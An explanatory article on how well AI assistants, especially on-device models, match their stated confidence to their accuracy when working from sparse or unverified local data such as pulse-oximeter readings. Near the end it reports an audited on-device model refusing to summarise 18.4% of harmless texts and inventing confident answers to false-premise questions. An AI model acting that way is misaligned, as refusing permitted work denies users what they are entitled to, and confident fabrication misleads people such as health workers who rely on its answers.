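# Calibration of AI assistants' confidence on limited or unverified local data

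## What it means for an assistant to be calibrated on local data

An AI assistant is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Some assistants are on-device models, which are language models that run on the user's own phone, laptop or other hardware and need no network. They answer from local data, the evidence available where they run, such as sensor readings, stored files, photographs and what the user tells them. This evidence is often sparse and often unverified. The questions here are how much confidence it can support and whether the assistant's stated confidence stays within that limit.

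Suppose a health worker in a clinic without an internet connection measures an unwell patient's blood oxygen with a pulse oximeter, a small sensor that clips to the finger and uses light to make its estimate. The reading is low, so she types it into an assistant on her phone and asks whether the patient is in danger. The patient may be short of oxygen or may just have cold hands, which can make a reading falsely low, according to the health site GoodRx. The Government of Canada's *Pulse oximeters* page warns that the reading can also look normal in people with dark skin when their true oxygen level is low. It advises people not to rely on the reading alone and to look for other signs, such as chest pain, a fast pulse or blue lips. MedlinePlus Magazine's *Getting an accurate read on pulse oximeters* reports the US Food and Drug Administration's advice that clinicians base treatment on readings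 over time. The assistant has no other signs or earlier readings unless someone supplies them. It can still answer "yes" in seconds, but it is hard to determine what percentage confidence it should attach to that answer.

### Where these assistants run, and what they do without

Clinics are a realistic setting for offline assistants. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John et al., 2026) reports tests of a maternal-health assistant for Android phones in Nigeria. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes one for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where health facilities cannot count on a connection and mobile data is expensive. It is still a research prototype and has not been field-tested. Other developers focus on wearables. *PocketTSLM* (2026) puts a model of about a billion parameters on a smartphone to interpret health measurements over time, and *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) compares small models on that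 kind of monitoring. In September 2025, Apple gave outside app developers access to its on-device language model, which also works offline (Apple, 2025). Survival LLM is a free emergency chatbot for laptops, which a reviewer tried in *I found a free AI chatbot that works without Wi-Fi* (Tom's Guide). According to the software company Red Hat, NASA has moved a medical assistant for astronauts from the cloud to disconnected hardware.

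Phone memory limits the size of these models. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes two that shipped in a word game: a file of about 600 megabytes for phones with at least 2 gigabytes of memory, and one of about 2.6 gigabytes for phones with at least 8.

A connected system has resources that the clinic assistant lacks. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that judged readings from home blood-pressure cuffs, scales and pulse oximeters. For each reading, it could call on 17 tools to retrieve patient data, including diagnoses, medications, earlier vital signs and clinicians' notes on previous readings. Without a network, an assistant loses most of this data unless someone has stored it on the device. It also loses open-ended search, so, as Okenla and colleagues point out, it cannot look elsewhere if the passages stored on the phone fit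 the question poorly. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) add that on-device models typically run with no server-side moderation, fallback model or human in the loop, so the user reads whatever the model writes.

### Thin data, false data and bad reasoning

The clinic assistant can go wrong in three ways, each with its own repair.

Local data is *limited* when there is too little of it to settle the question, even if it is accurate. For example, an accurate oxygen reading does not show whether the patient's oxygen dropped in the past hour or has been at that level for years, or how hard the patient is breathing.

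The data may also be false, because the finger was cold or the health worker mistyped the number. Evidence is *unverified* when nothing independent has confirmed it, which applies to the patient's statement that she has never had asthma as well as to the sensor reading. A single reading is usually both limited and unverified. Limited data needs a new kind of evidence, such as the breathing rate, while unverified data needs a check on the existing evidence, such as a reading from a second device or from a warmed hand. Ten readings from the same cold finger deserve hardly more trust than the first one.

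Finally, the data may be ample and correct but the model reasons badly, either because it never learned the relevant medicine or because it made a mistake at some step.

Researchers more often divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the input and cannot be reduced, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know and can be. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, classify under-specified context as aleatoric. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, disagree because an ambiguous question becomes answerable once the user clarifies it. Their view fits local data better, since it is often possible to add to a sparse record by taking another measurement. Neither scheme has a separate category for false evidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation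 Models* (2026) comes closer, listing both information missing from the context and errors that users type in.

A single confidence figure combines these sources. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 general-knowledge questions in three versions, one of which left out a detail needed to answer, and tested 16 ways of estimating confidence on five models. They scored each method on how well it identified answers that should be rejected, where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect. The confidence that models stated in words scored 0.61 on well-formed questions alone and 0.42 with the incomplete ones included. All 16 methods did worse on the combined set. The questions contained no false information, so the study bears on limited data but did not test unverified data.

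### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. *Internal confidence* is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. If "low oxygen" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the answer has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.6 here. *Stated confidence* is the certainty the model expresses in its answer, in words or as a number, such as "I am 80% sure." Users see stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging or refusing, but not the token probabilities.

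*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of methods for catching errors in small models, lists what other signals require. Token probabilities take one run of the model. Checking whether several sampled answers agree takes one run per sample, plus the comparisons. Reading the model's internal numerical state takes one run and access to that state. Checking against an outside source takes an external call, which the audit rules out for on-device use.

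A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal confidence because the stated number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns how people talk about being sure, which differs from how often they are right. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) point out in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that when a model writes "80%", it has also assigned some probability to writing that figure, and it is unclear which of the two numbers to trust.

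*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examined three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fitted one simple readout of the models' internal state to predict how often an answer would be right, and another to predict the confidence the model would state. Both worked to a useful degree, but they pointed in almost perpendicular directions (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). So the models carried information about their likely accuracy, but their stated confidence drew on something else. This accuracy information is also distinct from token probability, so the finding does not support relying on token probability as a measure of internal confidence.

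A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points higher on the same answers. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) finds no significant correlation between the two.

A model's internal confidence in an answer depends on the text that precedes it, so it shouldn't be treated as the true figure against which stated confidence is judged. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, the average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, the change reversed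 whether internal or stated confidence had the smaller calibration error. Some devices don't allow this comparison, as Pandey and colleagues note that Apple's interface does not expose the internal probabilities.

### Ten answers worked by hand

In this invented example, the clinic assistant answers a yes-or-no question about each of ten patients: is the patient short of oxygen? A hospital later establishes the correct answers.

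| Patient | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 6 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 7 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 8 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 9 | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 10 | 50% | no | 0.25 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

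$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. The four answers given at 90% confidence were right 75% of the time, a gap of 15 points. The four at 70% were right half the time, a gap of 20 points. The two at 50% have no gap. The ECE is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 14 points.

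ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Its eleven models, mostly large commercial ones answering exam-style questions, averaged 88% stated confidence and 79% accuracy. The clinic assistant averages 74% and 60%. The grouping can also change ECE a great deal. If the answer about patient 10 had been right, ECE would be 24 points with the three groups but 4 with all ten answers pooled, because underconfidence on the low-confidence answers would cancel overconfidence on the high-confidence ones.

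The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 2.50, so the score is 0.25. Lower is better, and 0.25 is poor because writing "50%" beside every answer would have earned the same score.

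*AUROC* measures discrimination, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 of them and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24, or about 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so adding five points to every figure in the table would leave it unchanged.

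A model can score perfectly on one of these measures and no better than chance on another. If it attaches 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores don't help a user find the one wrong answer in ten. Similarly, if the developer replaces every figure for the ten patients with 60%, ECE falls from 14 points to zero and the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24, but the health worker loses her only hint about which answers to double-check.

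Local data makes this a practical problem because the evidence on a single patient changes from minute to minute. Li and colleagues call a question together with the evidence available at a given moment an *evidence state*. If an assistant is right 50% of the time from one reading, and 90% of the time when it also has a repeat reading and the breathing rate, it could report 70% confidence in both states. If both states are equally common, it would pass the ordinary calibration test because it is right 70% of the time overall. But its confidence would be off by 20 points in each state, and would give the health worker no reason to take the second reading. Li and colleagues add a requirement that when new evidence changes the chance of a right answer, confidence should change by the same amount. They measure that chance for a particular model, so evidence that is enough for a large model may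 not be enough for a small one. Their tests used clinical cases and multi-step questions over Wikipedia, with no live sensors.

### Answering only some of the questions

An assistant can also decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those questions. With no threshold, the clinic assistant has 100% coverage and 60% accuracy. With a 60% threshold, it answers eight questions and gets five right, for 80% coverage and 62.5% selective accuracy. With an 80% threshold, it answers four and gets three right, so coverage drops to 40% and selective accuracy rises to 75%. The health worker then receives only one wrong answer, but she also misses three right answers she would have received with no threshold.

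Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse she considers a wrong answer than no answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores this by multiplying coverage by the difference between selective accuracy and the threshold. Not answering scores zero. At the 60% threshold, the clinic assistant scores 0.8 × (0.625 − 0.60) = 0.02, a small gain. At 80%, it scores 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.80) = −0.02, so a health worker who insists on 80% reliability would do better with no answers. The assistant's confidence ranked its answers well enough for the higher threshold to improve accuracy, but its overconfidence left accuracy below 80%.

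A developer who wants such a threshold will probably have to measure calibration from scratch. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3, whose smaller versions can run on local hardware. Ten cases are far too few to measure it. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates when a model has answered fewer than 50 questions. Someone also has to record each patient's outcome, and if the assistant doesn't report to a central server, its developer has no logs to work from. *PocketTSLM* acknowledges this difficulty for its own design.

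## How much confidence a single reading or a partial record allows

The health worker could calculate the probability of an emergency from her low oxygen reading using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. She would also need to know how common emergencies are among patients like this one, how often the sensor gives an alarm in an emergency, and how often it gives one when nothing is wrong.

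The numbers in this example are invented. Of the unwell patients at the clinic, 5% are having an emergency. A working sensor gives a low reading, which counts as an alarm, for 90% of emergencies and 10% of other patients. One sensor in twenty is stuck and gives an alarm every time.

### One alarm, then three more from the same sensor

In a hypothetical group of 20,000 such patients, 1,000 are in an emergency. Fifty of them have a stuck sensor, which gives an alarm, and working sensors give alarms for 855 of the other 950, for a total of 905 true alarms. Among the 19,000 patients who are not in an emergency, 950 have a stuck sensor, and working sensors give alarms for 1,805 of the other 18,050, for a total of 2,755 false alarms. So 905 of the 3,660 alarms are real, or about 25%.

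The health worker may well decide that a 25% chance of an emergency justifies calling for help. But an assistant that simply tells her the patient is in danger claims more than its evidence supports, even if that turns out to be true.

How much confidence an alarm justifies depends on how likely an emergency was before it sounded. If only 1% of patients were in an emergency, a patient with an alarm would have a 6% chance of being in one. If blue lips and a fast pulse had already raised the chance to 30%, the alarm would raise it to 73%. The alarm multiplies the odds by about 6.2 in both cases, but the assistant has to get the starting chance from another source, such as clinic records or the health worker's observations.

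Now suppose she repeats the reading and gets more alarms, while the patient's condition and the state of the sensor stay the same. After $n$ alarms in a row, the probability of an emergency is

$$P(\text{emergency} \mid n \text{ alarms}) = \frac{0.05\,(0.95 \times 0.9^n + 0.05)}{0.05\,(0.95 \times 0.9^n + 0.05) + 0.95\,(0.95 \times 0.1^n + 0.05)}$$

| Alarms | One sensor that cannot be stuck | One sensor that may be stuck | Chance that this sensor is stuck | Separate sensors, one alarm each |
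|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 81% | 42% | 51% | 67% |
| 3 | 97% | 43% | 58% | 93% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 41% | 62% | 99% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 29% | 75% | almost 100% |

The second alarm helps because chance errors rarely repeat. Of the 1,805 false alarms from working sensors, only about 180 would happen twice in a row and 18 three times. The 950 false alarms from stuck sensors repeat every time, and by the third reading they make up nearly all the remaining false alarms. A working sensor also misses one reading in ten during a real emergency, so true alarms are less likely to continue unbroken as the run gets longer. From the fourth alarm on, losing these true alarms outweighs the benefit of removing more false ones, and confidence falls. A very long run would bring it back to the original 5%, because the run would almost certainly come from a stuck sensor, which carries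 no information about the patient.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in several settings, including police line-ups. They used figures from earlier experiments, in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. How the probability changes as more witnesses agree depends on the fault. If bias is more common in line-ups with guilty suspects than in those with innocent ones, or the reverse, for instance, a long unanimous run brings the probability to a level other than the starting 50%.

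An assistant that ignored the possibility of a fault would report 97% after three alarms, when the evidence supports only 43%. The health worker can test the sensor by clipping it to her own healthy finger. If it stays quiet, it isn't stuck, and the patient's three alarms then support 97%. Without that test, a fourth alarm from the patient would lower the figure from 43% to 41%. Three alarms and one quiet reading from the patient would support 81%, about twice the figure for four alarms, because the quiet reading rules out a stuck sensor.

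### When a second reading counts as new evidence

One alarm from each of two separate sensors supports 67% confidence, compared with 42% for two alarms from the same sensor. The pair misleads only if both sensors are wrong, and under these assumptions their faults are unrelated. Repeating a reading on one sensor can average out only the errors that change from one reading to the next, because a persistent fault affects every reading equally.

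Two devices are not always independent, though. If a cold hand causes the false alarm, it will probably cause one on a second oximeter on that hand too, and the correct figure is then closer to 42% than to 67%. Bara (2026) points out in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that sensors with no common source can still share environmental noise, so a record of where each reading came from cannot prove that their errors are unrelated. The breathing rate would be better evidence here than a second oximeter, since a cold hand doesn't affect it.

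Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found cases in which repeated readings from one instrument support a hypothesis more than readings from several independent ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all sensors are faulty, and a faulty one gives an alarm at random in one reading out of ten. Two alarms from one sensor then justify 68% confidence, while one alarm from each of two sensors justifies only 57%, because two alarms in a row are good evidence that the sensor works. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that varied sources regain their advantage when faulty ones are systematically biased instead of random, although he found a further complication when independence comes in degrees. A stuck sensor or a cold finger is a systematic fault, so the usual preference for separate instruments still holds for the clinic.

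To apply any of this, software must track each sensor as well as each patient. *Sensor Validation Using Dynamic Belief Networks* (2013) describes a model that links a sensor's condition at one moment to its condition at the next, with some chance of deterioration in between. Once the program infers that a sensor is defective, it changes how it interprets later readings from that sensor, and possibly earlier ones.

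### How language models count repeated reports

A short program can do these calculations exactly if someone supplies the fault rates. A language model usually receives the readings as text and has to judge how much each one adds. Bara proves that the reports alone are not enough to judge this. Suppose two reports agree, each is right 70% of the time, and the starting odds are even. The correct probability is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first and 84.5% if it is independent. The text is identical in both cases, so any fixed answer must be off by at least 7.2 points in one of them. The assistant therefore needs a label on each reading that identifies the device and the time.

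The same problem arises when a model reads one record several times and pools its answers. Bara gave a small language model invented company memos, asked it to estimate revenue, and combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. When he treated every estimate as independent, the range contained the true figure 94% of the time with one estimate, but 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. The extra estimates made the range much narrower but no more accurate. With 16 estimates from 16 separate sources, the range contained the true figure 93% of the time.

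A formula accounts for the failure. If any two reports have errors with correlation $\rho$, then $m$ of them are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho\,(m-1)}$$

independent reports. Bara's estimates, which include the tendency of one model to repeat its own reading mistakes, put $\rho$ at about 0.81. Thirty-two estimates from one memo were then worth about 1.2 independent ones. Asking an on-device model the same question many times is useful for finding out how consistent it is, but it adds almost nothing to what is known about the patient.

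*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether models discount repeated reports correctly when they have all the facts. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that sent three reports each, with every report right 65% of the time. The prompt gave the starting odds and stated how strongly each source's reports depended on each other, so there was a single correct probability. Where the three reports from a source always agreed, they should have counted as one. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them as 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. Starting from even odds, a weight of 5.5 would turn a justified 65% into about 97%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct probability almost perfectly. They matched it far less often when the prompt described the dependence in words instead of exact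 figures, which is closer to what a clinic could provide.

Telling a model to count each source only once does not always fix this. The instruction cut Haiku's squared error from 0.031 to 0.001 when a source's reports were fully dependent, but raised it from 0.014 to 0.043 when they were independent. When reports are partly dependent, a second and third reading still add some information. At a moderate dependence of 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.7 independent ones.

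Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found better behaviour on a related task. They gave 13 models conflicting reports with stated origins and measured how often a change in the reports changed the model's choice. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed 2.0% of choices, having a second speaker pass on the same report changed 5.7%, and a report from a separate source changed 58.7%. The two results are compatible, since a repeat can inflate a model's probability without changing its answer, which makes the error harder for a user to notice.

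A model may recognise that one source is more reliable than another without using that fact. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but its choices did not change when Zhang and colleagues swapped the two records. Writing "this sensor has failed before" into the prompt may therefore not change the answer.

A model can also give the starting probability too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how a suggested answer changes a model's existing belief, using more than ten million trials with twelve models. Under Bayes' rule, the prior belief has a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, and were lower when the suggestion came from a tool than from a user. If a model treated the clinic's 5% starting figure the same way, one alarm would raise its estimate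 to between 48% and 78% instead of 25%. Kawada and Kellis did not test sensors or base rates, so this range only indicates how large the error could be.

### Requiring confidence to follow the evidence

For most questions nobody can write down fault rates as in the sensor example. Li, Shung and Stadie's evidence-state calibration avoids the need for them by measuring how often a model is right when it has a given set of evidence. Li and colleagues impose two criteria on the model's confidence, which it must give before answering. The first is ordinary calibration, applied to evidence states. The second is that confidence $c$ must change by as much as the success rate $p$ between any two states $s$ and $t$ of the same problem:

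$$c_t - c_s \approx p_t - p_s$$

The second criterion allows confidence to fall as evidence accumulates, as it should after the fourth alarm. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) instead uses the criterion that confidence should rise as more information becomes available. That is reasonable for conversations in which each turn resolves some ambiguity, but it would penalise an assistant for correctly losing confidence when a sensor may be stuck.

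Li and colleagues measure what the first criterion misses by splitting the squared error of a confidence estimate into two parts. For problem $i$ with $m_i$ states,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-p)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\big[(\bar c_i - \bar p_i)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\frac{1}{2m_i^2}\sum_{s,t}\big((c_t-c_s)-(p_t-p_s)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar c_i$ and $\bar p_i$ are the problem's average confidence and average success rate, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ averages over problems, giving more weight to those with more states. The first part is the error *between* problems, which is large when the model misjudges how hard each problem is overall. The second is the error *within* a problem, which is large when confidence fails to move with the evidence. The identity follows from the fact that an average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance.

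Suppose a model is right 20% of the time from one oxygen reading and 80% of the time once it also has the breathing rate. If it reports 50% confidence in both states, it meets the first criterion and the between-problem error is zero, but the within-problem error is 0.3² = 0.09. If it instead reports 40% and 100%, it is overconfident by 20 points in both states and fails the first criterion, but its squared error is only 0.04, all of it between problems. The health worker would also see confidence rise by 60 points when she adds the breathing rate, which equals the gain in accuracy.

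### Training a model to judge its own evidence

Li and colleagues' training method, SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), begins by breaking each complete case into versions that contain different evidence. Every version of a clinical case includes the patient's history and a different selection from the physical examination, imaging and other tests. All versions have the same question and correct answer, so any difference in success comes from the evidence.

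The model then answers each version ten times, and a grader checks the answers against the known diagnosis. The share of correct answers is the success rate for that evidence state. One case concerns a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in two of ten attempts from the history alone, in four of ten with the history and X-ray, and in all ten when it also had the biopsy.

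Next, a separate prompt presents the evidence and asks whether it is sufficient, with the letter A meaning "answer now" and S meaning "seek more information." The researchers do not let the model write a reply. They read the scores $\ell_A$ and $\ell_S$ it gives to the two letters and convert them into a confidence:

$$c = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_S}}$$

If the model initially considers A three times as likely as S, its confidence is 0.75. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to bring this number closer to the measured success rate $\hat p$, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

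$$-\hat p \log c - (1-\hat p)\log(1-c)$$

This loss is lowest when $c$ equals $\hat p$. For example, if the model was right seven times out of ten in a given state, the best output is 0.7. After training, the model produces its confidence from the evidence in a single step, without the correct answer.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the larger Kimi K2.6, on three sets of problems. MIMIC supplied 200 real emergency admissions, with a choice of four abdominal diseases. MedQA supplied 209 cases based on US medical licensing questions, and MuSiQue supplied 280 questions that require facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs. The study used three baselines: the A-or-S confidence before training, a probability stated by the model, and Platt scaling, which fits two numbers that stretch and shift the untrained confidence without changing the order of the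 cases.

SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained confidence, and by 5% to 28% compared with Platt scaling. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, the closest of the four in size to what a phone can hold. The Brier score here compares confidence with the success rate over ten answers. The "change correlation" measures whether confidence and success move together as evidence is added, and a perfect score is 1.

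| Method (Qwen3.5-4B) | Brier, MIMIC | Brier, MedQA | Brier, MuSiQue | Change correlation, MIMIC | Change correlation, MedQA | Change correlation, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.164 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Untrained A-or-S | 0.143 | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling | 0.097 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| SuffiCE | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

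Stated confidence had the worst Brier scores and responded least to new evidence. Simple rescaling supplied about 70% to 80% of the improvement in Brier score over the untrained confidence. A developer who only needs the right average level of confidence could use rescaling alone. The extra training mainly improves how confidence responds to new evidence, and for this model the benefit on MedQA was small.

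### The amount of evidence and its content

An untrained model might become more confident whenever its prompt contains more material. To test this, Li and colleagues gave models two of the three relevant MuSiQue paragraphs and one irrelevant paragraph, to keep the number of paragraphs constant. Accuracy was high only when the pair included the paragraph for the last step, but the untrained model's confidence was similar for every pair. On questions where each step depends on the one before, the untrained model was right only 6% of the time when the last-step paragraph was missing, yet its confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.16 for SuffiCE.

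One question asks when the Dutch reached New Zealand, but identifies the people and the country indirectly, through the history of slavery in New York and the filming of *The Lord of the Rings*. Given the two paragraphs that identify them, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly in none of ten attempts. Its confidence was 0.98 untrained and 0.16 with SuffiCE. Adding the paragraph with the date completed the evidence, but the model still succeeded in only three of ten attempts. Its confidence with SuffiCE rose to 0.34, close to that success rate, while its untrained confidence was still 0.96.

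The trained confidence was less accurate for the boy with Hirschsprung disease. From the history alone, it was 0.50 when the success rate was 0.20. Adding the X-ray doubled the success rate but left the confidence almost unchanged at 0.51. It did rise to 0.97 with the biopsy, which was the decisive evidence. The untrained confidence was at least 0.96 throughout.

These jumps can disappear in averages. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) reports that the diagnostic accuracy of Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 rises roughly linearly as patient information accumulates. Average accuracy can rise this way even if each diagnosis becomes clear suddenly, as long as that happens at different points for different patients. An assistant that raised its confidence by a fixed amount for every new entry in a record would match the average but still have the wrong confidence for most individual patients.

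A partial record can also be enough to settle a question. For example, if a risk score is already above the danger threshold, a missing item that could only add points would not change the result. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) compares incomplete records that settle the question with incomplete records that do not. Models often gave a verdict when the record was insufficient, and sometimes declined to give one when it was sufficient. Across models and prompts, better performance on one kind of record tended to go with worse performance on the other (a correlation of −0.45). This suggests that the prompts mostly made models more or less cautious without improving their judgement of which records were sufficient.

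A model that knows the relevant medicine can still get a diagnosis wrong by answering too early. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examined cases in which models had submitted a wrong diagnosis before reaching the point where annotators judged the evidence sufficient. When given the evidence up to that point, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases.

### Enough evidence for which model?

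The choice of model matters more on some tasks than on others. On the same MedQA test states, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen was right 44% of the time, the 9-billion one 50%, the 27-billion one 62% and Kimi K2.6 71%. On MIMIC, with only four diseases to choose from, all four were right 81% to 83% of the time. A developer therefore cannot reuse calibration results from a large model for a smaller one on a phone, and on some tasks the error would be substantial.

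A model can predict whether another model will answer correctly, but it seems to need to be fairly large. After training on Kimi K2.6's record of right and wrong answers, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen predicted Kimi's success about as well as Kimi did. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen fell well short of that, which matters if a model on a phone has to predict whether a stronger model could use the evidence stored there.

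The results of training also depend on the cases developers use. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B only on complete records, with no examples of missing evidence, its Brier score on MIMIC was 0.130, slightly worse than the 0.124 it had before training. A model trained on MedQA and tested on MIMIC ranked the cases better than an untrained one but was too cautious overall, and its Brier score rose to 0.167. The MIMIC set contains equal numbers of the four diseases by design, while a real clinic has its own mix. As with the 5% in the sensor example, someone would have to supply the local rate of each disease or collect enough local cases to estimate it.

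Both training and rescaling require cases with known answers, which a clinic with no follow-up may not have. Li and colleagues prepared the evidence states in advance and did not test live conversations, real clinical use or raw sensor data. They varied how much evidence the model had but did not insert false readings. Faulty readings from a stuck sensor would lower the measured success rate, so their definition could cover this case, but only if the training cases contained such faults about as often as they occur in practice.

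## Why models small enough to run on a device give poor confidence signals

A developer who has no local cases with known answers can still ask the model how sure it is and show the user its answer. Pandey and colleagues tested this on the language model that Apple lets outside developers use in their apps. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions, most of which it got wrong.

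### An audit of Apple's on-device model

The audited model has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. Pandey and colleagues ran it on an ordinary laptop and compared it with three open models of similar size: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3B. All four received the same three sets of prompts. The first contained about 2,900 factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Global-MMLU. The second had 110 questions with a false premise, such as asking about a property of something that does not exist, and 150 ordinary questions for comparison. The third asked for summaries of 310 harmless texts, including emails and news items.

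| Measure | Apple | Gemma | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| ECE, in points | 70.1 | 64.6 | 54.2 | 57.1 |
| Factual answers that were wrong at 80% confidence or more | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| False-premise questions that got an invented answer at 80% confidence or more | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmless texts the model refused to summarise | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
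| Summaries faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

When confidence is this constant, ECE is close to average confidence minus accuracy, so an ECE of 70 points means that about 29% of the Apple model's factual answers were right. The automatic grader required an exact match with the reference answer, apart from details such as formatting, so it may have rejected some acceptable wordings. None of the four models did noticeably better than guessing on AUROC, so this weakness isn't unique to Apple's model.

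The Apple model stood out for inventing answers to false-premise questions and for refusing harmless summaries. A badly chosen level of caution would not explain both, because more caution should reduce the inventions but increase the refusals. Apple offers developers a more permissive setting, but it changed the outcome for only one of 304 summaries. Still, another language model, used as a judge, rated the Apple model's summaries the most faithful of the four.

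### Whether a reader could spot the errors

A wrong answer does less harm if it looks doubtful. To find out whether the Apple model's wrong answers did, Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 short answers that it had given with high confidence, of which 858 were right. They measured 15 features that a reader can see, including length, readability, hedging words, specific details and the stated confidence. A simple classifier trained to predict from these features which answers were right reached an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible one reached 0.57. Both scores were below 0.60, which the researchers had set as the minimum for practical use.

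The same test gave 0.54 for Gemma, 0.59 for Llama and 0.64 for Ministral. The audit describes the Apple model's errors as harder to detect than any other model's, but Gemma's figure is slightly lower.

The 15 features leave out the meaning of the answer. A nurse who knows a drug's usual dose may notice that the assistant has suggested ten times as much, even if the sentence is fluent. The result applies to users who can judge an answer only by its tone and shape, as is the case for anyone asking about an unfamiliar subject. Pandey and colleagues did not test human readers, so they did not measure how often people miss the errors. For freely written answers, length was no help on trivia but gave an AUROC of 0.68 on arithmetic problems. Asking the model the same question several times worked better but took more computation.

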